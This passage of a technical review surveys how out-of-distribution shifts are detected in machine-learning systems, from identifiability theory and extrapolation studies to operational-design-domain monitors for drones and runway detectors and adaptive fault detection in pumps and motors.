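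Another remedy applies when the correlation has a known common cause. Winter, for instance, can bring both rain and darkness. *C-Disentanglement* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) divides the data by labels for such a cause and requires the latent dimensions to be independent only within each group. If rain and darkness are unrelated within each season, this requirement no longer conflicts with the data. Labels that captured only some of the common causes still improved the results.

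### Extra information that identifies the factors

Ng and colleagues review many ways to make latent variables identifiable. Researchers can record an auxiliary variable such as time, collect data from several environments, intervene on individual factors, use several views of the same scene, or provide labels. They can also restrict how the factors produce the image, as the orthogonality condition does.

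The rotation example shows why a second environment can help. Suppose the variance of rain is 4 in the second environment, while brightness is unchanged. The rotated dimensions then have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 there, so a model that requires independence within every environment would rule out the rotated code.

Some differences between environments are not informative in this way. If average rainfall rises by 3 but its variance stays at 1, the turned dimensions remain independent in both environments and only their means differ, so the turned code still fits. We can rule it out only if we also know that a single factor changed, because two of the turned code's dimensions moved. The paired images in the previous section provide the same kind of knowledge.

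The proofs can require many environments. For n latent variables with m directly linked pairs, Ng and colleagues assume at least 2n + m + 1 environments whose distributions differ in sufficiently varied ways. For the five conditions in the CARLA experiments, that means at least 11 environments if no pairs are directly linked and at least 21 if all ten are. The training data had eight scenes, and two of the five conditions never changed.

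*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) does not require environments in which only one factor changes, but it uses more environments to recover how the factors influence each other. The recovered variables may remain mixed with some of the variables that influence them. If cloud cover affects rain, for example, the recovered "rain" variable might still change with cloud cover, which would make it harder to attribute a shift to the right condition even though the theoretical guarantee holds.

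The method in *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) needs a number of environments that grows only logarithmically, and each environment can change several unknown factors at once. Its guarantees hold for finite samples, whereas identifiability proofs usually assume unlimited data. However, the method recovers a "mixing matrix", which implies that the observations are a linear function of the factors, and pixels are unlikely to depend linearly on a factor such as rainfall.

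### Tests on equipment with known factors

These guarantees have been hard to turn into working methods. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) describes a test that uses a tunnel with a light source, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. Five settings control the images: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. Different settings produce different images, and a network trained with labels could read all five settings from new images, so the images contained the information needed to recover them.

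They tested three methods, each from a different family, and none consistently recovered the factors:

- The first method uses several environments. It received 60,000 images, including a set for each factor in which that factor's average had shifted. The mean correlation between recovered and true factors was 0.285, where 1 is perfect. On simulated images with the same settings, it was 0.891.
- The second method compares different kinds of measurement of the same scene. It recovered the colours from camera images and light sensors, but not the filter angles, even when a sensor measured an angle almost perfectly.
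- The third method uses sequences and records of which factor the researchers changed at each step. The average R² between each factor and its assigned dimensions was 0.09 on real images and 0.12 on simulated ones.

The simulated images contained no sensor noise, and Gamella and colleagues think this is probably why the first method failed on real images. Noise can't explain the other two failures, because those methods did about as badly on simulated images as on real ones. The researchers suspect a combination of wrong assumptions and training difficulties, and say that small implementation choices had large effects.

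Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in a larger test, *CausalVerse*. They created realistic simulated images and videos with known factors in 24 settings, including traffic scenes, and found that methods of this kind remain difficult to apply when the visual content is complex, despite progress in theory.

### Conditions outside the training range

Even if the learned variables matched the real conditions perfectly within the training data, we would not know what the encoder does at 60% precipitation. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using models in which a condition selects a parameter λ, λ determines the distribution of a latent code, and the code produces the image. Two such models can match on every observed condition but differ on a new one.

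If a code follows N(λ, 1), and precipitation of 0%, 25% and 50% gives λ = 0, 1 and 2, two models can fit the training data perfectly but disagree at 60%. In one, λ is proportional to precipitation and reaches 2.4. In the other, λ levels off at 50% and stays at 2, so images at 60% have the same distribution as images at 50%. Yi and colleagues compare models through the log-density ratio between each condition and a reference condition, ln p(c | a) − ln p(c | a₀). Two models that agree on the observed conditions also agree on a new one if and only if the equations that link their ratios hold there too. An assumption such as proportionality can guarantee this, but the training images can't confirm the assumption.

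*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) measured how encoders behave under such conditions. The study trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches: a β-VAE, three methods that used paired images, ten networks trained directly on labels, and three networks pretrained on ImageNet. The four datasets were dSprites, 3D Shapes, photographs from MPI3D, and generated faces that varied in smile, age and hair colour.

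Each model had to output the values of all the factors in an image. For the β-VAE and the methods that used pairs, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a small network to read the factors from its code. About 30% of the images were available for training. The researchers compared a random split with three systematic ones:

- **Recomposition.** Each factor value occurs in training, but some combinations do not.
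- **Interpolation.** The test contains values that lie between familiar ones.
- **Extrapolation.** The test contains values beyond the training range, such as the two largest of eight object sizes.

The table gives the R² on MPI3D, the most realistic dataset. A score of 100% is perfect, and 0% is roughly what a model would get by always guessing the average.

| Model | Random | Recomposition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
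|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 79.4% | −6.2% | 10.9% | −9.9% |
| SlowVAE (trained on pairs) | 89.0% | −16.6% | −10.9% | −31.5% |
| Simple convolutional network | 99.8% | 34.7% | 26.3% | 18.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 26.3% | 29.4% | 22.0% |

Labels helped, but even networks that were almost perfect on the random split did badly on the three systematic splits. SlowVAE, which belongs to a family of methods with identifiability guarantees, had the lowest score on all three. Schott and colleagues point out that such guarantees apply only to the training distribution.

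The results were better on 3D Shapes, where the β-VAE scored 99.6% on recomposition and 90.8% on interpolation, but only 34.4% on extrapolation. The researchers suggest that the results were better because the floor, walls and object always appear in about the same place, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot. In MPI3D, the network first has to find the object. Images from a moving car's camera are more like MPI3D in this respect, so the regular grid that Träuble and colleagues saw on 3D Shapes may not appear with road images.

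The small network that predicts the factors had an R² of at least 99% on every split when the researchers gave it the true factor values instead of an encoder's output. The errors therefore arose when the encoders turned images into codes.

#### Which factors the models misread

In a further experiment, only one factor at a time took values not seen in training. The models still predicted the other factors about as well as on the random split, although the results varied more. Most of the error came from the factor with unseen values.

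Heavy rain should not greatly change the brightness reading, which makes it easier to identify which condition has shifted. But the rain reading itself becomes unreliable in heavy rain, when detection depends on it.

The supervised and pretrained models also erred in a consistent direction, placing unfamiliar values too close to the training average. Schott and colleagues measured this by dividing the distance between the predicted value and the training average by the distance between the true value and that average. This ratio is 1 when the prediction is as far from the average as the true value, and 0 when the model predicts the average itself. For these models, it was mostly between 0 and 1.

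Suppose precipitation in training ranges from 0 to 50%, with an average of 25%, and the true value is now 60%:

| Ratio | Predicted precipitation | Outside the training range? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | Yes |
| 0.9 | 56.5% | Yes |
| 0.7 | 49.5% | No |
| 0.4 | 39% | No |

Any ratio below about 0.71 brings the prediction back inside the familiar range of 0 to 50%, so a detector that checks only whether the reading lies in that range would miss the shift. For example, it might report 39%, which is an ordinary value.

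We don't know how often this happens in VAE detectors, because the researchers measured the ratio only for models that predict factor values directly. The CARLA detector raised a rain alarm when precipitation rose from 40% to 60%, so its encoder preserved at least some of that shift. But the similarity VAE's road dimension did not detect the new city.

### Why predictions return to familiar values

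Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar pattern in classification and regression networks. As images or texts became less like the training data, the networks' outputs tended to approach a constant, which was often close to the best single answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a network that minimises squared error, that answer is the average of the training targets.

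This trend appeared across eight datasets, three training objectives, and both convolutional networks and transformers. The researchers' explanation is that features from unfamiliar inputs overlap less with the directions that the later layers respond to, so the signal shrinks as it passes through those layers. The output then depends mainly on constants stored in the network. The trend has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and the researchers don't claim to know exactly when it will occur.

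The same reasoning suggests a risk for VAEs. If an encoder had to output one fixed code for every image, the code would carry no information about the image, so the best choice would be the code with the smallest KL penalty, which is the prior. If the encoder's output reverted toward this constant as images became less familiar, the KL score would fall. In the earlier example of a familiar image that scores 2.25, moving the code halfway to the prior (μ = 0.75 and σ = 0.6) would cut the score to 0.47. Kang and colleagues didn't test VAEs, so this is an inference, but it would fit the β-VAE detector's poor result on fog.

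A supervised network can give a more useful warning if it predicts both a value and its uncertainty. In Kang and colleagues' regression experiments, the predicted variance increased with the shift. A rain estimator with this property might output 40% ± 5 in familiar conditions and 40% ± 20 in a storm. A detector could raise an alarm based on the wider margin even though the estimate looked normal. But the margin would not identify the cause, since other unfamiliar conditions might also widen it.

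### Large pretrained encoders

An encoder pretrained on a large and varied image collection has probably seen heavy rain, even if the engineer's own dataset contains none. Conditions outside the engineer's training range may then still be familiar to the encoder. Schott and colleagues compared networks with and without ImageNet pretraining, and the table shows their R² on the extrapolation tests:

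| Network | MPI3D photographs | MPI3D simulated images | 3D Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.0% | 14.9% | 62.8% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 54.1% | 11.2% | 46.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.7% | 9.8% | 67.8% |
| ResNet-101, pretrained | 41.6% | 5.6% | 34.8% |
| DenseNet | 7.0% | 4.0% | 48.5% |
| DenseNet, pretrained | 38.9% | 34.3% | 53.2% |

Pretraining helped all three networks on the photographs. On the simulated images, only DenseNet clearly improved, and on 3D Shapes both ResNets had lower average scores after pretraining. Some averages are uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 15 points for the pretrained ResNet-50 on 3D Shapes. Pretraining may have helped more with photographs than with simple computer graphics because ImageNet consists mostly of photographs. Even the best result on the photographs, 54.1%, was far below the 99.8% the same network reached on the random split.

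These networks are old, and newer pretrained encoders were trained on much larger datasets. Features from such encoders made steering more robust in Mallak and Maalouf's driving experiments, but better steering doesn't show that the features record which condition changed. If an encoder produced the same features in rain and in dry weather, the car would steer well, but a detector that used those features could not detect the rain. To check, one could train a small network to predict precipitation from the frozen features, using images with 0 to 50% precipitation, and then test it at 60%.

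## Measuring the operating conditions directly

Engineers can measure operating conditions directly instead of learning the variables from data. An encoder trained on summer images may represent a frosty road much like a summer one, but a thermometer can read −5 °C without any examples of frost. Engineers specify the conditions in which a system should work, measure them while it runs, and raise an alarm when a measurement leaves its permitted range. The measurements can come from sensors, from metadata stored with each image, or from simple properties of the image, such as its average brightness.

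### The operational design domain

The written list of conditions is the operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from the car industry, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted it in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). EASA defines the ODD as the operating conditions "under which a given AI/ML constituent is specifically designed ...". The constituent is the part of a system that contains the trained model.

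The full definition covers the range of each operating parameter, the distribution of values within that range, and dependencies between parameters, where the permitted range of one depends on the value of another. These correspond closely to unseen-value, frequency and combination shifts. The guidance also defines two kinds of data that pass a check of the ranges when they shouldn't:

- **Novelty.** The data lie inside every listed range but would be outside the ODD if the list included another parameter. Dirt on the lens was an example earlier.
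- **Inlier.** The data appear to be inside the ODD because of an error, such as a wrong unit. A temperature of 30 °F is just below freezing, but software that reads it as 30 °C would not raise a frost alarm.

This wording dates from March 2024, and EASA describes the document as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. It published a draft third issue of the guidance in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). An EASA conference paper in September still listed the draft as "proposed" (EASA, 2026).

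The ODD of a trained component can be narrower than the conditions in which the whole vehicle operates. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) specified both for a drone that stood in for an air taxi. The drone used an onboard network to detect people on the landing site.

| Condition | Whole aircraft | Person detector |
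|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |

They based the narrower ranges on the available training data and engineering judgement. People take up fewer pixels when the drone flies higher, and its speed can blur the image. The same approach works for a fixed camera. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, describes a weld-inspection system whose ODD specifies image brightness, limits rotation to 30° in either direction and allows the workpiece to shift by up to 5 millimetres.

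### Checking the ranges in flight

The monitor took the drone's speed, camera angle and position from a flight controller. Satellite positioning gives altitude relative to a standard model of the Earth's shape, so the software subtracted the terrain height, which it looked up on a stored map. It then only had to check whether the drone's height above the ground was between 20 and 50 metres.

If the drone climbs to 80 metres, it violates the altitude rule, so engineers know the cause of the alarm immediately. Identifying the cause doesn't depend on disentanglement, and the rule works as well at 80 metres as at 51. Engineers can also inspect and test the rule without any images. But the result depends on the accuracy of the measurement, and an error in the terrain map could cause a false alarm or hide a real departure from the range.

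Torens and colleagues made twelve test flights. On six, they deliberately left the detector's ODD by flying the drone too low, too high or too fast, or by tilting the camera by 45°. On the twelfth flight, they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the images. The planned altitude of 40 metres, speed of 5 m/s and straight-down camera angle were all within range, so the rules alone could not have detected the blur.

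### Four properties of the image

The drone therefore had a second monitor that computed four numbers from each image, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- **Brightness** is the average grey value.
- **Saturation** is the average strength of the colours, which haze can reduce.
- **Entropy** measures how varied the grey values are, and serves as a substitute for contrast.
- **Edges** is the share of pixels where a filter finds a sharp change in grey value.

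The entropy is H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i. The score is H divided by 8 bits, the maximum for 256 grey values. An image in which all 256 values are equally common scores 1. If fog reduced them to 64 equally common values, the entropy would fall to 6 bits and the score to 0.75.

Torens and colleagues fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, to each property's values in the training images. They choose cutoffs beyond which there are too few training images to trust the network. Suppose the share of edge pixels, v, averages 10% and has the density 9(1 − v)⁸. Cutoffs that exclude 1% of the distribution at each end would flag images with less than about 0.1% or more than about 40% edge pixels.

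Unlike altitude, these numbers measure the image rather than the conditions that produced it. Low saturation can come from haze, grey concrete or a camera fault, so it is only a clue to the generative factor responsible. The four properties also do not capture what the image shows. An upside-down image has the same four values as the original, so this monitor could not detect the inversion.

Separate cutoffs also miss unusual combinations. Torens and colleagues check the properties together using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the training average after allowing for correlations. Suppose brightness and saturation have a correlation of 0.8 in training. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 1.6. If it is 1.5 above average on one and 1.5 below on the other, the distance is 4.7. However, the calculation accounts only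 for correlations between pairs, so it would give all eight combinations of rain, darkness and heavy traffic in the earlier example the same distance.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested both of these approaches together with a third, which looks for errors by the main network. They distinguish three kinds of monitor:

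- A **domain monitor** checks whether the specified operating conditions hold.
- An **image monitor** checks whether the input resembles the training data. The VAE detectors described earlier belong to this group.
- A **model monitor** examines the main network's internal values or output for signs of an error.

A traffic-sign detector from Hodge and colleagues shows why all three could be useful. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a detector meant for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may contain too few examples. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of how engineers set up its training.

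Dario and colleagues call the second kind "OOD monitoring" and use OOD only for inputs inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. They exclude methods that use the main network's internal values, because an alarm could then mean either that the image is unusual or that the network has processed it incorrectly.

#### The landing conditions

Their experiment used YOLOv5-n, a small object-detection network, to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD has four requirements. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, there must be clear daylight without bad weather, and the aircraft must be inside the landing cone of exactly one runway. Six parameters define the cone:

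| Position | Range | Orientation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° | Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | Yaw | −10° to 10° |

Because the position is defined by angles, the allowed sideways offset shrinks as the aircraft approaches the runway. If the distance and the lateral angle are measured from the same point, the aircraft can be about 390 metres to either side at 3 nautical miles but only about 10 metres at 0.08 nautical miles. The roll limit does not change with distance, so an aircraft banked at 10° would pass the check about 150 metres from the runway, just as it would at 3 nautical miles.

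The images came from LARD, a dataset of landing approaches with both synthetic images and real footage. Its training set has 12,212 synthetic images from Google Earth Studio, but only 7,868 of them, or 64%, were inside the landing cone. A detector trained on all of them would have classified the other 36% as normal too. Dario and colleagues removed those images, then trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and kept 1,458 images of five other runways for validation.

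The domain monitor checked only the six ranges, because the metadata contained no information about weather or lighting. The image monitor fitted beta distributions to the same four properties as the drone's monitor and rejected an image if any property was outside its usual range, but it did not check combinations of properties.

To build the model monitor, the researchers recorded the values in the network's last layer before the output each time the network correctly detected a runway in the training data. They divided these records into groups and drew a box around each group, with a lower and an upper limit for every value. A new detection counted as suspect if its values fell outside all the boxes.

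#### Results on clean images

The clean test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, some of them outside the landing cone. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images, meaning that it missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there or located it too imprecisely.

Dario and colleagues used three measures, each a share of the whole test set. Safety gain is the share of images that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted. Availability cost is the share that the network got right but the monitor rejected. The last column is the residual hazard divided by the share of accepted images.

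| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. The error rate was 17.7% on the images they accepted, only slightly lower than the 20.2% on all images. The model monitor alone achieved most of this improvement while rejecting about 11% of the images.

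The domain monitor caught only slightly more errors than rejecting the same number of images at random would have. It rejected 20.5% of the images, and the network was wrong on 22% of those, compared with 20% of the whole test set.

Dario and colleagues say the monitors complement each other because their combined safety gain, 9.7%, is close to the sum of their separate gains, 12.7%. But three monitors that rejected images at random would show a similar pattern, because their rejections would overlap only partly. The results on corrupted images, described below, are better evidence that the monitors do different jobs. The researchers also conclude that the monitors reject too many images for use in safety-critical systems.

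The image monitor rejected 19% of the clean test images, more than its cutoffs would suggest. Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example cutoff. If the monitor used that cutoff at both ends of the distribution for each of its four properties, it should flag at most 8% of images that follow the fitted distributions. The training images show only 22 runways, so thousands of images may cover only a small range of surroundings. The test also included positions outside the landing cone, which may have changed the image properties.

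### Fog that the position data cannot show

In a second test, Dario and colleagues altered the same images with fog, noise, excess brightness and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. They left the domain monitor out of this test because the recorded position and orientation of the aircraft stayed the same, so the monitor's decisions would not have changed. The ODD excludes fog, but that rule has no effect unless something measures visibility.

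The table shows five of the 15 combinations. Each monitor's column gives its safety gain, followed by its availability cost.

| Change | Network wrong | Image monitor | Model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 8.9%, 31.1% | 5.0%, 7.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1%, 66.6% | 8.0%, 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0%, 13.4% | 6.2%, 10.8% |
| Strong brightness | 60.5% | 60.5%, 39.5% | 20.4%, 9.8% |
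| Strong noise | 81.6% | 81.6%, 18.4% | 4.7%, 8.5% |

The image monitor rejected 40% of images in light fog, 79% in medium fog and 95% in heavy fog. Several learned detectors described earlier failed on fog, including the β-VAE detector and plain likelihood, which performed worse than chance. The results can't be compared directly because the images and false-alarm rates differ. But the four-property check has a lower and an upper limit for each property, so it can flag an image for having unusually few edges or weak colours, whereas likelihood tends to be higher for such plain images.

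In five of the 15 combinations, the image monitor rejected every image, which reduced the residual hazard to zero. It also rejected almost every image with light noise, although the network was still right on 68% of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice.

The image monitor rejected 19% of images with medium frosted blur, the same share as for clean images, even though the network's error rate had nearly doubled. The blur evidently changed the runway's appearance without moving the four averages far enough for the monitor to detect it. The model monitor caught fewer than one in eight errors on noisy images at every noise strength. It checks the network's detections, so it may have had nothing to check when noise hid the runway completely.

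### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which answers written questions about an image, could name conditions that have no sensor of their own. Adding a condition then takes a new line of text instead of new equipment or training data. For *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) collected ten images of each of 232 concepts, including 12 weather conditions, road markings, signs and other road features, and tested four models on them without further training.

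The instructions made a large difference. Given all 232 concepts in a single list, GPT-4o identified the correct one in 40% of the images. Recall rose to 73% when the researchers divided the concepts among five "experts", including one for weather, and gave each one steps to follow. This required five queries per image and more than 24,000 tokens (pieces of text) of instructions. In another version, GPT-4o first identified the type of road and then considered only concepts that suited it. Recall was 22%, because a mistake in the first step could rule out the correct answer.

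The next table compares the models using the best instructions. It also includes a test on Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street images with broader and more common categories. In that test, the models also had to locate each object.

| Model | Recall, all concepts | Recall, weather | Precision, Mapillary | Recall, Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 72% | 82% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 69% | 71% | 98% |
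| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 77% | 80% | 91% |
| Molmo-72B | 45% | 32% | 46% | 94% |

Llama 4 Maverick's lead over GPT-4o on weather amounts to about six images out of only 120. Ünal and colleagues chose images that showed each concept clearly, mostly in daylight, and these are easier to interpret than the images a car's camera often records. They also gave each image only one label, so the 232-concept test could not count false reports. On Mapillary, 29% of Gemini's detections were wrong. In a moving car, a false report of a forbidden condition could cause an unnecessary stop.

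The researchers conclude that 73% recall is too low for a model to monitor the ODD on its own in a vehicle. They suggest using the models to check routes in advance, when people can correct mistakes. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

*VLM-CASE* (2026) runs a vision-language model on board a car, but only in the CARLA simulator. The researchers fine-tuned the model to report road surface and visibility from the front camera. The car can then adjust its speed, following distance and steering before it loses grip or its view of the road, while a separate formal safety model limits its motion. The car would still need another sensor to distinguish wet and icy roads that look identical on camera.

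## Which changes of condition should raise an alarm

A car's camera never films exactly the same conditions twice, so a detector that reported every change would raise alarms almost constantly. False alarms can also cause correct outputs to be discarded. In the runway experiment, the network was right on about three-quarters of the images that the three monitors rejected.

Engineers therefore have to decide which factors matter. One way is to split z into relevant factors r, which determine the correct answer, and irrelevant factors n, which do not:

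P(y | r, n) = P(y | r)

For steering, the curve of the road belongs to r, while cloud cover and rain belong to n. But the network's answer can depend on n even when the correct answer does not, as in the CARLA crash. The two questions have separate answers, as these examples for a driving network show:

| Change | Does the correct answer change? | Does the network make more errors? |
|---|---|---|
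| Differently shaped clouds | No | No |
| Much heavier rain | No | Yes |
| A familiar kind of bend | Yes | No |
| An unfamiliar obstacle | Yes | Yes |

An alarm is useful in the second and fourth rows. The last column describes one particular network, so it can change after retraining.

### Should a classifier simply cope?

Much of the OOD literature counts an input as normal if only factors irrelevant to its class have changed. In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) justify this by saying that the classifier should be able to classify such inputs correctly. They test detectors on ordinary photographs mixed with corrupted and restyled ones and count only new classes as OOD, so a detector that flags a blurred photograph of a dog raises a false alarm.

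Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) reply in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* that researchers are still working on classifiers that cope with new conditions, which suggests that none exist yet. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues themselves note that ordinary classifiers generalise poorly beyond their training data, which makes it hard to tell a familiar class in new conditions from a new class.

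Safety engineers start from the range of conditions they have tested. Dario and colleagues describe inputs outside that range as threats that may or may not cause a failure. An alarm at 60% precipitation can be justified even if the network would have steered correctly, because nobody has evidence that it would. If a network makes no errors on 300 independent test images from a given set of conditions, engineers can be 95% confident that its error rate in those conditions is below about 1%, but they can't put any such bound on its error rate in heavy rain if they have no test images from heavy rain.

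It is reasonable to train a classifier to work well under changed conditions, but switching off the alarm for a particular condition is justified only if tests have shown that the classifier works well under it.

### A new load or a fault

Separating changes that should raise an alarm from those that should not is especially important in machine monitoring. A heavier load changes the pressure, vibration and current of a healthy machine, and a fault changes them too, but the operator wants an alarm only for the fault.

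Suppose a healthy pump's pressure is always twice its flow rate. In training, the flow varied from 1 to 3, so the pressure varied from 2 to 6. If the operator raises the flow to 5, the pressure rises to 10, and a detector that checks only pressure raises a false alarm. If a leak lowers the pressure from 6 to 4 at a flow of 3, the same detector misses it, because 4 is within the training range. Pressure minus twice the flow is 0 at the higher flow and −2 with the leak, so a detector that checks this difference raises an alarm only for the leak.

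*Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (Sun and Fink, 2025) applies this idea to machines whose normal behaviour is too complicated for a simple formula. The paper divides the inputs into control variables w, which the operator or control system sets, and sensor measurements x. A change in p(w) is a new operating condition, while a change in p(x | w) suggests a fault. The rain detectors instead looked for changes in the conditions and assumed a fixed generator. The two approaches are consistent if the machine's health is treated as another generative factor. A fault is then an unseen value of health, and the detector must respond to changes in health while ignoring changes in load.

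#### How TARD adapts

Sun and Fink's method, TARD, has two networks. The first is an autoencoder trained on healthy data from a machine with a long record. It receives both w and x but reconstructs only x, so an unusual control setting doesn't by itself count as an error. The second is a small network trained on a few healthy samples from the new machine. It uses w to predict a correction to the reconstruction and keeps adjusting to the average and spread of w while the machine runs. TARD raises an alarm when the remaining error, smoothed over time, exceeds a threshold.

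The correction is meant to depend only on w, so that a fault visible in x can't influence it. The paper contradicts this by also listing the autoencoder's prediction, which depends on x, as an input.

The data came from two laboratory facilities that pump mixtures of fluids through pipes. The Cranfield facility has 22 measurements and two control variables, the air and water flow rates. Researchers introduced six faults there and made them gradually worse where possible. TARD had 2,500 healthy samples for adaptation in each fault case. The second dataset, PRONTO, covers 20 operating conditions and three faults, and TARD had 500 samples for adaptation.

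The comparison methods were the autoencoder without adaptation; AdaBN, which rescales the network's internal values using the average and spread of each new batch; and MMD, which trains the network to give data from both machines similar features. The table shows the F1 score followed by the AUROC for five of the harder faults.

| Fault | No adaptation | AdaBN | MMD | TARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
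| Air-line blockage, Cranfield | 43%, 61% | 43%, 61% | 47%, 64% | 70%, 61% |
| Open bypass, Cranfield | 53%, 65% | 60%, 66% | 56%, 66% | 69%, 67% |
| Separator blockage, Cranfield | 63%, 73% | 65%, 74% | 64%, 73% | 79%, 83% |
| Air leak, PRONTO | 62%, 78% | 36%, 63% | 51%, 74% | 76%, 92% |
| Diverted flow, PRONTO | 11%, 50% | 51%, 62% | 51%, 60% | 69%, 78% |

The F1 scores overstate some of the gains. According to the fault times in the paper, the machine was faulty for about two-thirds of the air-line recordings, so an alarm that was always on would have an F1 score of about 80%, higher than TARD's 70%. TARD's AUROC for this fault was no better than without adaptation. The improvements for the separator blockage, the air leak and the diverted flow are more convincing because the AUROC rose too.

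TARD treats a change in w as harmless, which can be wrong if the fault itself changes w, for example when a control system increases the flow to compensate for a leak. At Cranfield, the air flow rate counts as a control variable, and a blocked air line might lower it. TARD could then treat part of the fault as a new operating condition, which may be why it separated this fault so poorly.

#### Faults absorbed by adaptation

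AdaBN lowered the F1 score for detecting the air leak from 62% without adaptation to 36%. Sun and Fink explain that a method that adapts to every batch also adapts to faulty batches. Suppose a sensor normally averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and a leak lowers it to 7. On the original scale, the new reading is three standard deviations below normal. If every sample in the batch comes from the leaking machine, AdaBN makes 7 the new average and the deviation disappears. The fall in F1 fits this explanation, although the paper doesn't trace individual missed leaks. AdaBN did help with the diverted flow, so adapting to the sensors isn't always harmful.

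Without adaptation, the usual problem is false alarms. Sun, Ammann and colleagues (2024), who published an earlier version of the method under the same title, studied industrial pumps at two stations. They note that a model trained on one unit can have a high false-alarm rate on another, because healthy units run under different conditions.

### A separate threshold for each load

*Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues, September 2026) takes a different approach. Its network predicts the signal from one kind of sensor, such as vibration, using only the others, such as current and temperature. The network never receives the signal it has to predict, so it can't copy a faulty signal from input to output, as an ordinary autoencoder may. A large error means that the sensors' signals are no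 longer related in the usual way.

One test used a motor with a broken rotor bar. The network was trained on healthy data at 0% and 25% load and tested at five loads. The table compares its AUROC with those of two autoencoders, one for the best single sensor type and one that receives all the signals joined together.

| Load | Cross-sensor prediction | Best single sensor type | All signals joined |
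|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 50% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 75% | 87% | 43% | 78% |
| 100% | 61% | 24% | 43% |

At full load, both comparison methods usually gave the healthy motor a higher score than the broken one. The new method did better but was still not far above chance. Even when the training data included full load, the AUROC was only 73%.

The score also depends on the load. Suppose healthy windows score 1 at low load and 3 at high load, while faulty windows score 2 and 4. A threshold can separate them at each load, but no single threshold works for both loads, because a healthy machine at high load scores above a faulty one at low load. The experiments showed this pattern, including a test on a brushless motor in which the AUROC was at least 86% at every speed but only 68% when the researchers pooled all the speeds.

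They therefore keep a separate average μ and standard deviation σ of healthy scores for each operating condition. The detector raises an alarm when a score exceeds μ + κ_alarm·σ, and updates μ and σ only when a score is below μ + κ_update·σ, where κ_update ≤ κ_alarm. For example, if μ = 1, σ = 0.1, κ_alarm = 3 and κ_update = 2, then a score above 1.3 raises an alarm, a score below 1.2 updates the statistics, and a score in between does neither. The scores from a sudden fault don't enter the average, so they can't make the fault look normal.

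A slow fault can still go undetected. If each update moves μ a tenth of the way towards the new score, the score can rise by up to 0.02 per window indefinitely without raising an alarm, because μ follows it. Each window lasts a tenth of a second, and Jensen and colleagues say that degradation often takes months, so the rise per window would probably be well below that limit.

The method also requires the operating condition to be known and to be one of a finite set. It assumes that a machine that was healthy before a change of load is still healthy immediately afterwards, which is risky if a heavier load could itself break the machine. One test imitates a more realistic mixture of healthy and faulty periods, but each new load still starts with healthy data, as the method assumes.

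With the adaptive threshold, the F1 score for the broken rotor bar was 94% after training at only the two lowest loads. On another test bench, it was 97% after training at only the lowest of three loads. Despite this high score, the detector raised many false alarms on the second bench. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that about nine in ten test windows there were faulty and that the detector flagged roughly 60% of the healthy ones. The same calculation gives a false alarm rate of about 6% for the broken rotor bar.

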